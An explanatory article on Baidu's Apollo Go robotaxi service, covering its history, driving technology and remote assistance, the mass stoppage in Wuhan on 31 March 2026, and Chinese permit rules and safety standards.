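# Baidu Apollo and Apollo Go: how the robotaxi service works, how it is regulated, and what is known of its safety

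## What Apollo and Apollo Go are, and how they grew

Apollo is the autonomous-driving platform of Baidu, the Chinese internet company best known for its search engine. The name covers open-source software, a partner programme for carmakers and suppliers, and the in-house system that drives Baidu's own robotaxis. Apollo Go is the robotaxi service that uses this in-house system. Passengers in China know it as Luobo Kuaipao (萝卜快跑), roughly "radish, run fast", and hail its cars through an app. By Baidu's count, the cars were carrying passengers or being tested in 30 cities in China and abroad by October 2026.

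Some vocabulary is needed to follow the story. Engineers grade driving automation from 0 to 5, and at Level 4 the car drives itself within set conditions and needs no human to take over. Its operating domain is that set of conditions: the roads, weather, hours and speeds within which the designers mean it to drive. A safety driver is an employee in the car who can take control. A fully driverless service has no employee in the car, though it may still lean on people elsewhere. Remote assistance is the help that staff at a control centre give, over a network, to a car that cannot proceed alone. A minimal-risk manoeuvre is what a car does by itself when it cannot continue safely, such as pulling over or stopping in its lane. (Stopping in a lane is not always harmless, as drivers in Wuhan found on 31 March 2026, when scores of Apollo Go cars halted in traffic.)

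### From research project to open platform

Baidu began researching self-driving cars in 2013. For some years, separate units handled the work. The trade site 42HOW, in *Lu Qi's departure*, lists one for Level 4 cars, another for Level 3 cars (which drive themselves at times but need a human ready to take over) and an in-car software business called Car Life. On 1 March 2017 Baidu merged them into the Intelligent Driving Group (IDG) and put Qi Lu in charge. Lu had joined from Microsoft that January as president and chief operating officer. According to Caixin Global's *Baidu Shares Sink After Key Executive Steps Aside* (2018), he turned a struggling search company towards artificial intelligence, cloud computing and autonomous driving.

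Baidu launched Apollo later in 2017 as part of that shift. Baidu made no cars and needed companies that did, so it offered driving software that anyone could download and adapt, and formed an alliance of carmakers and parts suppliers around it. Other firms could build on Apollo instead of writing a driving system from scratch. By the end of the year, the Chinese government had named Baidu's platform the national open AI platform for autonomous driving. But Baidu kept its robotaxi system in-house, so outsiders can't tell from the public code how an Apollo Go car will behave on the road.

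In May 2018, after Lu had been in the job for sixteen months, Baidu announced that he could no longer work full-time in China for personal and family reasons. Caixin Global reported that Baidu's shares fell about 9.5% in a day, their sharpest drop in almost three years. Investors had evidently tied the new strategy to Lu.

Wang Jin (also spelled Wang Jing), who had led the Level 4 unit before the merger, left to found a rival called JingChi, and in late 2017 Baidu sued over alleged misuse of trade secrets. JingChi later renamed itself WeRide and now competes with Apollo Go. Baidu also sells carmakers driver-assistance systems, with which the human at the wheel remains the driver. It set up an electric-car brand, Jiyue, with the carmaker Geely, but Jiyue ran short of money and collapsed in December 2024.

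### From safety drivers to empty front seats

Fortune (2025) dates the introduction of Apollo Go to 2019. From then until 2021, passengers in Changsha, Beijing and other places rode with a safety driver on board. The service got its Chinese brand name only in August 2021, according to FintecDaily's (金融科技日报) *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026), so Chinese accounts may date its start two years later than English ones.

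In 2022 Wuhan and Chongqing gave Baidu its first permits to charge for rides with no employee in the car. This was a bigger step than the launch, at least commercially, because a robotaxi with a safety driver still carries the wage bill of an ordinary taxi, plus the cost of the sensors and computers. Fully driverless paid rides began in Wuhan in August 2022, and other cities followed, each with its own conditions. Beijing let Baidu begin fully driverless demonstration rides in March 2023, according to *萝卜快跑*, the Chinese technology site DoNews' running index of its Apollo Go coverage. Shenzhen allowed paid driverless rides in its Pingshan district that June.

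Apollo Go grew fastest in Wuhan. In February 2024 its cars began crossing the Yangtze, which connected the service areas on the river's two banks. The zone eventually reached 3,000 square kilometres, nearly twice the area of Greater London, and FintecDaily calls it Apollo Go's largest fully driverless operating area in China. The company says that by October 2025 the service no longer used safety drivers in any mainland city where it operated.

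As of February 2025, Apollo Go's only presence outside mainland China was still a licence to test in Hong Kong. Less than a year later, it had opened a fully driverless commercial service in Abu Dhabi, and Dubai followed in the second quarter of 2026.

### Forecasts against delivery

At Baidu's developer conference in December 2021, Robin Li, the company's co-founder and chief executive, forecast that Apollo Go would be in 65 cities by 2025 and 100 by 2030. It fell far short of the 2025 figure. Fortune counted 11 mainland cities in February 2025, and China Daily reported a worldwide total of 22 in October. By February 2026 the total was 26, according to Baidu's *Announcement of the Fourth Quarter and Full Year 2025 Results* (2026). That was 40% of Li's forecast for 2025, and it included foreign cities where the cars were only being tested.

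At its recent pace, Apollo Go also looks likely to miss the 2030 target. It added eight cities in the twelve months to October 2026, but would have to add about 17 a year to reach 100 by the end of 2030.

Some of this was outside Baidu's control, since a robotaxi company needs the authorities' permission to enter a city. But Baidu's priorities also seem to have changed. On the earnings call for the third quarter of 2026, Li said that Apollo Go would concentrate its resources on the cities with the strongest demand and commercial potential, and get more use out of each car. That is a sensible plan for making money, but it is hard to reconcile with expanding quickly to 100 cities.

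A more recent promise is harder to check. In January 2026, when Apollo Go received Dubai's first permit for fully driverless testing, DoNews reported a plan to expand the fleet to more than a thousand cars. In November Baidu announced that it had doubled its Dubai fleet during the third quarter, but gave no number. The fleet could have grown from 50 cars to 100, for example, or from 400 to 800, so an outsider cannot tell whether the plan is on track.

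### Who runs it

Wang Yunpeng heads the Intelligent Driving Group. Wang joined Baidu in 2012, ran its autonomous-driving business unit from 2018, and took over the whole group from Li Zhenyu in November 2023. Li Zhenyu became an assistant to Robin Li and head of the company's AI ethics committee, according to TechNode (2023), which relied on an internal memo obtained by the Chinese outlet LatePost. TMTPost's *Baidu Restructures Its Autonomous Driving Unit* (2023) adds that Wang would report directly to the chief executive. One later article dates the appointment to April 2024, but the reports from the week of the change are better evidence.

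That later article, by Wang Tiemei (no apparent connection to the executive), is also the fullest account of the changes in 2026. *趴窝60天后，武汉人呼唤萝卜快跑* (王, 2026), which appeared on a platform for self-published writers, reports two personnel changes in June. Chen Jingkai, an engineer who had spent 24 years at Baidu and worked on Apollo's architecture from its early days, announced his departure. At about the same time, Li Yuxin became head of product for Apollo Go under Wang Yunpeng. Li had led Baidu's consumer AI-agent business and shipped its Xinxiang app after about 30 days of development. Baidu did not formally announce Li's move. Chinese press reports say that Apollo Go had never had a dedicated head of product, and that separate teams had handled the passenger app, operations, customer service and the timing of launches in new cities.

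*萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (凤凰网科技, 2026), from the technology channel of the news site ifeng, gives Chen's title as chief scientist of the group. It reports that management's main aims have shifted from test mileage and permit numbers to a "positive gross margin" (revenue above the direct cost of providing the service) and a business model that works.

The two accounts may amount to a single source, because the ifeng article appeared two weeks after Wang Tiemei's and shares several of its details and phrases. Wang Tiemei traces the gross-margin goal to the first internal letter Wang Yunpeng sent as head of the group, long before Chen left and before the Wuhan outage. That timing complicates any claim that the engineers lost out to the accountants in 2026. Neither article establishes why Chen left.

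### Break-even in Wuhan

In August 2025 Baidu's Robin Li told investors that Apollo Go had broken even per car in Wuhan. According to a commentary on the business site Huxiu, *武汉Robotaxi模式能否走向全国？* (虎嗅, 2026), this means that what a car earns covers the direct cost of operating it. The service as a whole can still lose money, because research, software development and head-office costs are not counted.

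Companies also differ in what they count as a direct cost, and the most important item to ask about is the price of the car. Baidu put the price of the RT6, its sixth-generation robotaxi, at 204,600 yuan. If a car lasts five years, the purchase alone comes to about 112 yuan a day. FintecDaily gives a peak of 20 rides per car per day in Wuhan, and Wang Tiemei gives a fare of 4 to 16 yuan for a ten-kilometre trip, compared with 18 to 30 yuan in an ordinary taxi. Twenty such trips at the top fare would bring in 320 yuan. On these rough numbers, a car could break even or fall well short depending on whether the company counts the car's purchase price.

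Pony.ai, a Chinese competitor, has published more detail than Baidu. When it announced that its newest robotaxis in Shenzhen had turned an operating profit per car in February 2026, it reported 23 rides and 338 yuan of net revenue per car per day. Baidu has not disclosed its fleet size, so outsiders cannot calculate the same figures for Apollo Go.

A result in Wuhan does not automatically carry over to other cities. Passengers wait and cars drive a long way to each pickup if a city has too few cars, while the cars compete for rides if it has too many. Huxiu argues that the right number depends on where people live and work, on fares, and on how many pickup points a city allows, and that Baidu has yet to show it can repeat the result elsewhere. In Shenzhen, the obvious test, fully driverless rides rose by about 170% from the second quarter of 2026 to the third. Without the number of cars or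 the revenue per car, it is unclear whether each car was busier or there were more cars.

### Thirty cities

Apollo Go's city count has kept rising through a difficult year, from 28 in August (Baidu, 2026) to 30 as of October. The later figure comes from Baidu's third-quarter release of 16 November, as reported by DoNews in *百度Q3财报* (杨, 2026). The total includes both commercial services and tests. Apollo Go runs a fully driverless commercial service in Dubai, is testing on open roads in London with Uber and Lyft, and is running fully driverless tests on Hong Kong's airport island. The release's robotaxi news did not mention Wuhan. Around the same time, local officials there told residents that Apollo Go was conducting road tests in one of the city's development zones to prepare for a staged return to commercial service.

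## How the cars drive, who helps them, and the Wuhan outage of 2026

### One ride, step by step

Passengers use the app to choose a boarding point and a destination from a fixed list. Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar who studies automated driving, rode Apollo Go cars in Wuhan in early 2025. He reports in *Comparing Robotaxis* that some places inside the service area were nearly two kilometres from the nearest boarding point. If something blocks the exact stopping spot, the car seems to wait for it to clear instead of stopping a few metres away. At one popular location, this caused a queue of robotaxis.

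The passenger unlocks the door with a code and taps a screen to start the ride. The car then drives using its sensors and a stored map. An undated press release, Mobile World Live's *Apollo Go robotaxis give travel experiences a lift*, lists 12 cameras and 8 lidars per car. A lidar measures distance by timing the reflections of laser pulses, so it works in the dark and gives the shape of an object directly. Cameras detect things that lidar can't, such as the colour of a traffic light.

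A high-definition map records lane edges, stop lines and traffic lights far more precisely than a navigation app does. A car can match its sensor readings to the map to work out which lane it is in and what lies beyond the next bend. But a faulty map can stop the service even when the cars work properly. This apparently happened in Wuhan in August 2024, when a map fault led Apollo Go to suspend operations, according to FintecDaily.

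Wuhan also installed equipment beside the road. Chen Li's 2020 presentation on the city's test zone describes a first phase covering 28 kilometres of streets, with roadside sensors, adapted cameras and radio units that report traffic conditions to a central platform over a purpose-built 5G network of 24 large and 46 small base stations. Those streets are a tiny part of Apollo Go's later service zone, so unless the city greatly extended the equipment, the cars must have done most of their driving in the zone without it.

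In the traditional design, the software turns all this into movement in four steps. It first identifies the objects around the car, then predicts where each will be over the next few seconds. A planner compares possible paths and speeds and chooses a combination that keeps the car clear of the predicted positions. A controller then turns that plan into steering, braking and acceleration. The cycle repeats many times a second, so the car can quickly change its plan if a cyclist swerves.

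When the predictions are uncertain, the simplest response is to slow down or wait. A passenger told Qianjiang Evening News (2024) that the car drove at about 50 km/h where the limit was 60 and overtook slow buses without trouble. At complicated turns, though, it waited for oncoming vehicles that were still far off, while drivers behind it honked. Smith heard similar honking at left turns in Wuhan, and never saw the car exceed 72 km/h on expressways with a limit of 80. Smith also stresses that a few uneventful rides can't show that a system is safe. If waiting doesn't solve the problem, the car needs help from a person.

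### The RT6 and the cars before it

Baidu presented the RT6 in 2024. According to Huxiu, it cost 60% less than the previous model, whose price must therefore have been about 510,000 yuan.

Both generations were in service in Wuhan when Smith visited. The older car seats three people in the back and none in front, and has ordinary hinged doors and a rotating main lidar. The RT6 seats one in front and two in the back, has a sliding rear door, and appears to use only solid-state lidars, which do not spin. It still has a steering wheel, under a cover. Its screen is arguably a step backwards, because it no longer shows nearby road users and the path the car plans to take around them. Smith found the RT6 smoother, but noted that there could be many explanations.

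In November 2026, Wang Liang and Yang Ze, two senior engineers in Baidu's driving group, told a reporter that their newest simulator uses both cameras and lidar. Yang said the combination gives the system more information than vision alone. The Chinese commentator Wang Tiemei writes that Robin Li told staff in an internal talk that Apollo Go would move towards "pure vision", meaning cameras with little or no lidar, and connects this to the falling price of the car. The engineers' remarks are the better guide to what Baidu is doing now because they are on the record and more recent.

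### From separate modules to a large model

The four-step design lets engineers check whether detection, prediction or planning was at fault when a car brakes for no reason. Its weakness is that each step passes on only a summary. If the detection step passes on only a pedestrian's position and speed, a glance over the shoulder may never reach the planner.

An end-to-end model replaces much of this chain with one large neural network, trained to go from sensor data to a driving path. Baidu calls its large driving model Apollo ADFM (Autonomous Driving Foundation Model). Such a network can use details that the interfaces between modules would leave out, but it is harder to inspect. Lucia (2026), in *Baidu Tests a New Way to Train Robotaxis*, reports the view of Wang Liang of Baidu that virtual testing helps catch problems before the less predictable end-to-end models go into large-scale use.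 Seyfferth (2026), in *Baidu stellt Weltmodell Apollo World vor*, reports that 100 robotaxis were already running on a new architecture at about the same time. That would be a small part of the fleet, which suggests that Baidu is switching gradually.

Baidu does the virtual testing in Apollo World, which it unveiled in Shenzhen on 3 November 2026. Apollo World is a world model, a neural network that generates what happens next in a scene and what the car's cameras and lidars would register. It runs as a closed loop, in which simulated drivers and pedestrians respond to the robotaxi, their responses change the simulated sensor data, and the driving software has to deal with the result. In a replayed recording of a real street, the other cars do the same thing whatever the robotaxi does. The closed loop lets Baidu test whole trips as well as single manoeuvres.

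Baidu says the system can generate up to 100,000 kilometres of driving a day. The company compares this to about three years of road testing by one car with a safety driver, according to Reuters' *China's Baidu launches AI model simulating road environment for robotaxis* (2026). That comparison assumes the car covers only about 90 kilometres a day. At 300 kilometres a day, the same distance would take 11 months.

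Baidu says each new version of its driving model takes more than 700,000 kilometres of road tests on average, a distance the Apollo World simulator could generate in a week. The real fleet covers far more ground, roughly 400,000 kilometres a day. Its cumulative autonomous distance rose from 240 million kilometres in October 2025 to 390 million a year later. But Baidu can't responsibly try out an unproven model on paying passengers, and ordinary driving contains few emergencies. A simulator can repeat a near-collision a thousand times with small changes. The number of kilometres simulated, however, doesn't show whether the simulated pedestrians behave enough like real ones.

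### What the remote staff do

Baidu and Waymo, the American robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, give remote staff different powers. According to Smith, when an Apollo Go car needs help, a remote driver in Baidu's Wuhan support centre uses car-like controls to steer, brake and accelerate. Waymo says its remote staff answer questions and give advice, while its software keeps control of the car.

Smith could not tell from the back seat whether or when a person had taken over, but suspected it several times. At those times the car drove more assertively and the steering wheel turned more gradually. Once the car got stuck between two streams of merging traffic on an expressway, and Smith believes a remote driver freed it.

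A person steering a car remotely needs live video with very little delay, because at 60 km/h the car travels almost 17 metres in a second. An adviser who only confirms that a lane is clear can work with a slower connection. If the connection breaks while a person is steering, the car's software must take over again immediately or stop the car.

A remote driver can steer only one car at a time, so a centre can look after a large fleet with few staff only if cars rarely need help and need it at different times. By January 2025, this kind of remote work had become common enough in China that the China Communications and Transportation Association (2025) was drafting operating rules for it.

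A year before the outage, Smith asked what an Apollo Go car would do if the remote driver did not respond. Baidu's Level 4 label would be accurate if the car could reach a safe state alone, but Level 3 would arguably be more accurate if the car ended up in an unreasonably dangerous position while waiting. The standard example of a safe state is a stop on the shoulder or elsewhere outside the moving lanes, though Smith complains that the concept has become "rather hopelessly confused".

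### The night of 31 March 2026

Wuhan police received the first reports of Apollo Go cars blocking roads at 8:57 pm, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis suffer mass malfunction on Wuhan roads* (2026). The trouble probably began slightly earlier, at around 8:45, judging by two passengers' accounts. City News Service's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Paralyzed in Wuhan, Stranding Passengers* quotes a passenger named Zhou, who boarded at around 8:30 and whose car stopped a little over ten minutes later. Another passenger, Lu, said at about 10:40 that the wait had lasted nearly two hours.

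A traffic police officer gave the usual figure of at least 100 cars in a video published by the Shanghai outlet The Paper, according to Li and Woo of Reuters. One later Chinese commentary gives 80 to 100. Some cars stopped in the fast lane or in the middle of elevated roads with their hazard lights flashing. One motorist's dashcam recorded at least 16 stopped cars in 90 minutes, according to Futurism's summary of reporting by Wired.

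Police reported no injuries, but Wired found evidence of at least three collisions. In one, a motorist hit a stationary robotaxi after the car ahead swerved around it at the last moment.

Passengers could open the doors, but many stayed inside because getting out meant stepping into moving traffic. Lu described trucks speeding past on both sides on the Third Ring Road.

Passengers have given conflicting accounts of the SOS button. One passenger, whose car stopped just after turning a corner, saw a message that staff would arrive in five minutes. After ten minutes the passenger pressed SOS, and an agent answered within seconds, blamed a network fault and offered a refund. The passenger opened the door and walked away. Another rider, in an August report on ifeng, said that the system cut off repeated SOS calls and that it took more than 20 attempts to reach the ordinary hotline.

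Lu gave differing accounts of the SOS system. Lu told City News Service that it was useless, but Wang Zhen (2026), in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, reports Lu saying that the car left the main carriageway only after the system responded. Both could be true if the button failed at first and worked later. The wider pattern would fit a call centre that answered a few early callers and then ran out of staff, but the reports give too few exact times to confirm this.

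Reaching customer service did not always help. According to an account in Insurance Journal (2026), a 26-year-old livestreamer got through after more than a dozen calls over 30 minutes, and the agent advised staying in the car. After an hour in the car, the passenger called the police, who arranged for someone to drive the car to a safe place. Zhou waited an hour and a half for a specialist who never came, until passing traffic police helped. Officers reached Lu at about 11 pm with an Apollo Go driver.

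Police and Baidu staff seem to have used this method generally, going from car to car to lead the passengers away and remove the vehicles. According to TechNode's *Apollo Go robotaxi glitch in China's Wuhan triggers major traffic delays* (2026), they had brought all the stranded passengers to safety by the early hours of 1 April. Baidu offered Lu two free rides and two 20-yuan vouchers. Zhou said the company charged the full fare.

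### What probably stopped the cars

In their notice, the police gave a preliminary finding of "system failure", a term too broad to identify the cause. The leading explanation is that the cars lost contact with Baidu's servers and responded with a minimal-risk manoeuvre, in this case stopping where they were. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University in Shanghai, argued that a communication failure between the cars and the backend was more likely than a fault in the driving software, because so many cars stopped at the same time. Other experts cited by the Internet Info Agency (2026) also suspected the communication links.

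Some evidence from the night supports this. About half an hour after Lu's car stopped, a recorded voice in the cabin blamed a "network issue", and the agent who answered the SOS call gave the same reason. Both explanations came from Baidu, though the agent may have been repeating a script. If there was a network fault, it was probably not a general failure of Wuhan's mobile network, since passengers were phoning the police. It more likely involved Baidu's servers or the cars' connection to them.

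A lost connection is still the best guess at the cause, but some details fit it less well. Zhou's car gave repeated warnings of a problem before it stopped, and another passenger saw a message that gave the "driving system" as the cause. Tech Brew's *The day the robotaxis froze* (2026) puts the Wuhan fleet at more than 1,000 cars. If that is right, the roughly 100 cars that stopped were only a small part of the fleet. Many of the others may have been parked or charging, the police count may have been too low, or the fault may have reached only some of the cars. A server that sent out bad data, such as a faulty map or software update, could also stop many cars at once without any break in the connection. TechNode's analysts also allowed for a flaw in the algorithms.

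The ifeng article on the hundredth day after the outage states the cloud explanation as fact but names no source, so it should not count as confirmation. On 2 April an official at Wuhan's transport bureau promised that the authorities would publish the findings of their investigation. Five months later, when cars were back in parts of the city, FintecDaily reported that Baidu had still not disclosed the cause or the details of its repairs. Huxiu's account of 27 November gives no cause either. The outage was serious enough that China suspended new robotaxi licences, according to Semafor's *China slows robotaxi rollout after system failure* (2026).

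Baidu has made two changes that passengers can see, though neither makes a car less likely to stop in a fast lane. Cars that returned to service in other cities carried a card showing where to find the emergency door release and the escape hammer. In August, Baidu updated the risk notice in its app to list network faults, lost communications, hacking and power failures as known risks that riders accept when they order a car.

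### Why so many stopped together

Human drivers also have breakdowns and make mistakes, but rarely all at once. Robotaxis in one fleet share servers for routing, navigation and remote assistance, as Tech Brew points out, so a single fault can affect all of them.

Suppose a city has 1,000 robotaxis and each has a one-in-1,000 chance of stopping on a given evening. If the causes are independent, about one car stops per evening, and a tow truck can deal with it. If the only cause is a shared server that fails on one evening in 1,000, all 1,000 cars stop together once in almost three years, on average, and none stop on other evenings. The average is one car per evening either way, so a table of breakdowns per kilometre would look the same in both cases.

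A failure that affects many cars at once also overwhelms the remote staff, the hotline and the recovery crews, because they all receive their calls at the same time. If the failure is in the connection, remote drivers can't move the cars even if there are enough drivers. Backup brakes or a second computer in each car would not solve this, because they protect against a broken part in one vehicle.

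Waymo had a related failure in San Francisco in December 2025. A power cut put out traffic lights, and the cars sent remote staff so many requests for confirmation at once that a backlog formed and some cars blocked the road. Smith's *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* quotes the explanation Waymo published within days, in which the company also said its cars had successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions.

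The remedy requires both better planning and cars that can handle a lost connection on their own. Smith and a colleague, Matt Wansley, have called for emergency plans that involve local officials and cover lost communications, overwhelmed remote staff and robotaxis that obstruct the road. An Apollo Go vehicle that loses its connection still has its cameras, lidars and onboard computer, and Zhu argues that it should ideally be able to pull over to the roadside using only those. A draft national standard that China completed in June 2026 would require cars to stop safely without remote help.

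## Permits, protest and rules in China, and entry to other countries

### A ride before permits existed

On 5 July 2017 Robin Li rode in the passenger seat of a self-driving prototype on Beijing's Fifth Ring Road while Baidu streamed the trip live to its developer conference. Gu Weihao, a Baidu director, sat behind the wheel and kept his hands off it throughout, according to CGTN's *Chinese police looks into Baidu's billionaire CEO's self-driving ride* (2017).

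Beijing's traffic police opened an investigation. In a statement quoted in Reuters' *Baidu investigated after CEO tests driverless car on Beijing roads*, they supported the technology but wanted companies to test it "legally, safely and scientifically". *Baidu chief takes spin in a self-driving car* (Fan, 2017) explains that the law required a qualified driver to operate every vehicle properly. Journalists disagreed about how the law applied to self-driving cars. Sixth Tone's *Baidu CEO Reprimanded for Riding in Autonomous Vehicle* reports that China had banned tests on public roads until it passed legislation, while an AFP story on Solar Daily describes a "legal grey area". AFP also reports that the car seemed to cross a solid line and cut off another driver, which is an offence whether or not a car is self-driving.

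A Shanghai lawyer told Sixth Tone that the fine might be only 200 yuan. That November, Li confirmed that he had been ticketed and joked that mass production could not be far off if the police were already ticketing driverless cars, according to Yicai Global's *Baidu will start small scale autonomous minibus trials in July next* (2017). The police had no separate rules for driverless cars, so they had to treat this one as an ordinary car with a careless driver.

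### From test plates to paid rides

Chinese cities made rules for autonomous vehicles before the national legislature did. Yu, Zhu and Zheng (2025) argue in *Autonomous Vehicles Regulation in Beijing* that conditions were not yet right for a national law. The ministries of industry, public security and transport set a common framework for testing, and a consultation draft of those national rules left provinces and cities to write the detailed rules and run the tests.

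Under Beijing's early testing rules, a joint group from the city's transport, police and industry bureaus oversaw tests of self-driving cars. Baidu received five temporary plates, which allowed it to test on 33 roads totalling about 105 kilometres in less-populated areas. The cars first had to pass evaluations over more than 5,000 kilometres at a closed site, and each test driver needed at least 50 hours of training, according to Trend Micro's *Baidu Gets the Green Light for Testing Self-Driving Cars in Beijing*.

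Beijing's Autonomous Vehicle Regulations, in force since 1 April 2025, set out the full permit process for robotaxi companies. A company first applies to the city's economy and information technology bureau for a road test. The bureau reviews the application and decides which roads the company can use for the test, and the traffic police then issue temporary plates. Once the company has finished the test and met the conditions, it can ask the same bureau for permission to run a "demonstration application", in which the cars carry people.

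To go further, the company needs a safety assessment by experts or an approved testing laboratory. If the cars pass, it can apply to the transport bureau to join a "road application pilot", the stage at which the service becomes a transport business. The bureau reviews the operating area, the number of cars, the staff and the emergency plan. It also works with other bureaus to set the total number of vehicles for each use, so the city can cap the robotaxi fleet even if every car passes.

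Removing the safety driver is a separate step that can come at more than one stage. Beijing's implementing measures of October 2025 require companies to test with a safety officer before testing without one, according to the online guide *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026). Its author compiled it with the help of language models and warns that it is not authoritative. Baidu had already gone through a similar sequence. Beijing's transport authorities let it test five fully driverless cars, according to S&P Global's *Baidu wins permit to conduct fully driverless vehicle tests in Beijing*, and driverless passenger rides followed in March 2023.

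Other cities set numerical requirements for each step. Jiangmen, in Guangdong, requires a company to have at least 20 plated or registered cars in China, 200,000 kilometres of road tests, 100,000 kilometres of demonstrations and 10,000 passengers carried before it may charge for driverless rides. These thresholds are low for Apollo Go, whose fleet drives more than 300,000 kilometres a day.

According to Hubei Daily, Wuhan was the first Chinese city to publish a policy for commercial pilots without safety drivers, and by the end of 2023 it had opened 3,379 kilometres of road in 12 districts. Amara reports in *China's Wuhan city issues regulations to promote intelligent connected vehicle development* that the city's regulation took effect on 1 March 2025 and supports everything from road tests to full commercial operation. In Yicai's *Over 50 Chinese Cities Issue Self-Driving, Intelligent Connected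 Vehicle Rules*, law professor Zheng Fei says the Wuhan and Beijing regulations promote the use of the cars, while earlier laws in Shenzhen and Shanghai dealt mainly with testing.

China also has a separate national route, which approves the vehicle itself. In November 2023 four ministries invited carmakers to submit Level 3 and Level 4 models that were ready for mass production. Duan Zhichao and colleagues (2023), lawyers at the firm Han Kun, note that a safety officer had to sit in the driver's seat during these trials. This requirement made the route a poor fit for Baidu, whose robotaxi business depends on having no one in that seat.

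### Remote staff, insurance and blame

The Chinese Ministry of Transport's *(Trial) Guidelines on Transportation Safety Services for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) require a safety officer on board every "highly automated" taxi. A "fully autonomous" taxi may instead rely on at least one remote officer for every three cars if the city government approves.

The guidelines take their terms from the national grading standard, in which "highly automated" means Level 4 and "fully autonomous" means Level 5. Baidu describes its cars as Level 4. On a literal reading, every Apollo Go taxi needs an employee inside, yet cities had been licensing taxis without one since 2022. Cars on test plates may be exempt, because the guidelines cover only vehicles that the industry ministry has approved as products. The drafters may also have used "fully autonomous" loosely for any taxi without a driver, which is how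 the guidelines' American translators summarise the rule.

At this ratio, a thousand cars on the road would need at least 334 remote officers on duty. Even with that many, if all the cars stopped at once and each officer could steer only one, passengers in about two-thirds of the cars would have to wait.

Shanghai went further in October 2026, seven months after the Wuhan outage. Test and demonstration cars without a safety officer inside must by default have one remote officer each, though the city may allow one officer for every three cars. If a car can't continue, the company must send someone to it within 15 minutes of the failure. That is hard to do for a hundred cars at once, but the limit forces companies to decide how many recovery crews they need.

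The ministry requires the compulsory traffic insurance that every car carries, plus insurance for the operator's liability to passengers. Beijing requires both, along with supplementary commercial insurance.

The rules on accidents give officials much more information than they give the public. Under the ministry's guidelines, a car must store data from at least the last 90 seconds before an accident or a failure of the driving system. This includes video, the car's speed and any remote-control commands, so investigators should be able to tell whether software or a person was steering. Operators must tell the local transport department about any accident that causes injury or death. In Beijing, staff must promptly report a crash to the traffic police unless the damage is minor and nobody disputes the facts. The company must also supply data or an analysis when officials ask. The city publishes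 a yearly assessment of autonomous driving, but the regulation does not require it to include a count of crashes.

Shanghai requires a company to suspend the activity concerned and report within 24 hours after an injury, a death, an airbag deployment or an event with "major social impact". The last category could cover an outage like Wuhan's even if nobody was hurt.

Chinese law does not fully settle who is responsible when the software is driving. Beijing's regulation leaves the police to handle violations and crashes under national rules, and the national traffic law still has no chapter on automated cars. A draft revision published on 28 August 2026 would add one. If a car broke a traffic rule while driving itself, its manufacturer or importer would be responsible for the violation, and would have to prove any claim that the automated system had nothing to do with it. A robotaxi's manufacturer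 and operator may be different companies, which would then have to agree on who pays.

The Supreme People's Court issued guidance on compensation that September. Courts are to apply the existing civil code and traffic law, victims can sue the producer or seller over a defective vehicle, and judges can order companies to hand over complete driving data. Access to this data matters most to injured pedestrians, who have no other way to find out what the car detected.

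Beijing's fines are small. A pilot operator that fails to provide qualified safety staff and refuses to correct this can be fined 10,000 to 30,000 yuan, at most about 15% of the price of one RT6. The serious penalty is losing permission to operate.

### The protest of 2024

Apollo Go began a nearly citywide service in Wuhan on 19 June 2024, and within weeks it was the subject of a national argument about jobs. Its fleet was still small. Zhai (2025), in *Can Driverless Taxis Ensure Safety and Punctuality?*, puts it at around 400 cars with about 1% of the market, while some 29,400 ride-hailing cars worked in the city on an average day, not counting ordinary taxis.

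Apollo Go's four hundred cars can't have taken much work from the average driver, but their low fares were a greater threat. At the midpoints of Wang Tiemei's price ranges, a robotaxi ride costs less than half as much as the same trip in an ordinary taxi. A driver who lives on fares can't match that for long. Baidu did not claim to break even per car in Wuhan until a year later, so if fares were already that low, they probably did not cover the cost of the rides. Drivers who complained of unfair pricing had a reasonable case, even though Apollo Go's market share was tiny.

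Other motorists complained about hesitant robotaxis, but fear of job losses seems to have influenced the government more. Bloomberg's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* reports that residents protested against the cars and that regulators froze new approvals for several months in late 2024 to calm the public.

Bloomberg's explanation for that freeze fits the timing better than another possible cause, the map fault that halted the Wuhan service in August 2024. Zhai described a "policy cooling-off period" of nearly six months that was ending around the New Year, which puts its start in early July, before the map fault and at the height of the argument over jobs. The fault may still have prolonged the freeze.

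Beijing's regulation, passed on December 31, 2024, also includes a general principle that policies on technology, industry and employment should be coordinated. City officials can act on this principle by using their power to limit the number of cars.

### The second freeze and the return to Wuhan

After the outage of 31 March 2026, the authorities suspended Apollo Go's service in Wuhan while they investigated. In April the industry ministry and two other agencies called in officials from cities with robotaxis or pilot schemes and told local governments to review their own operations. By 29 April, according to people who spoke anonymously to Bloomberg, China had stopped issuing new Level 4 licences. Companies could not add robotaxis to their fleets, start new test projects or enter new cities.

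The freeze also affected companies whose cars had not failed. Pony.ai and WeRide kept their existing services running, but their shares fell about 2% on the news. There is a case for including these companies, since any fleet that depends on shared servers could fail in a similar way. That case would be stronger if the authorities had published what went wrong, because competitors could have checked their own systems for the same fault.

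Regulators finished the industry review in late June and resumed issuing permits city by city in July, according to The Star's *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze*. One of the first new permits went to Momenta, another Chinese developer, for trials in Shenzhen, where the city government had lowered its barriers to entry and was exploring whether to open the whole city to robotaxis. The freeze had lasted about three months, half as long as the 2024 slowdown.

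In early July, Wuhan residents began posting pictures of Apollo Go cars back on the streets. Some of the cars had safety drivers. By August, passengers could hail cars in parts of the city. In one development zone, however, the cars were still limited to road tests in November. This put the company, which had run China's largest driverless service, back at the first stage of the permit process there.

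### The national safety standard

On 30 July 2026 China published GB 44721-2026, its first mandatory safety standard for Level 3 and Level 4 driving systems. It takes effect on 1 July 2027 and replaces a voluntary standard from 2024.

Before launching a model, the manufacturer must give regulators a safety dossier, often called a safety case. It describes what the system does and how it works, identifies the risks, and explains how the company has reduced them. *China Unveils First Mandatory Standards for L3, L4 Autonomous Driving* (Xiao and Ge, 2026) reports that a 17-page appendix sets out what the dossier must contain. The manufacturer also needs a safety management system that covers development, software updates, suppliers and the response to accidents.

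The check has three parts. Inspectors review the company's safety management and then audit the dossier, and an independent laboratory tests the system in simulation, on a track and on the road. Companies can't pass by driving many uneventful kilometres, and a good track score can't make up for a dossier that overlooks a serious risk.

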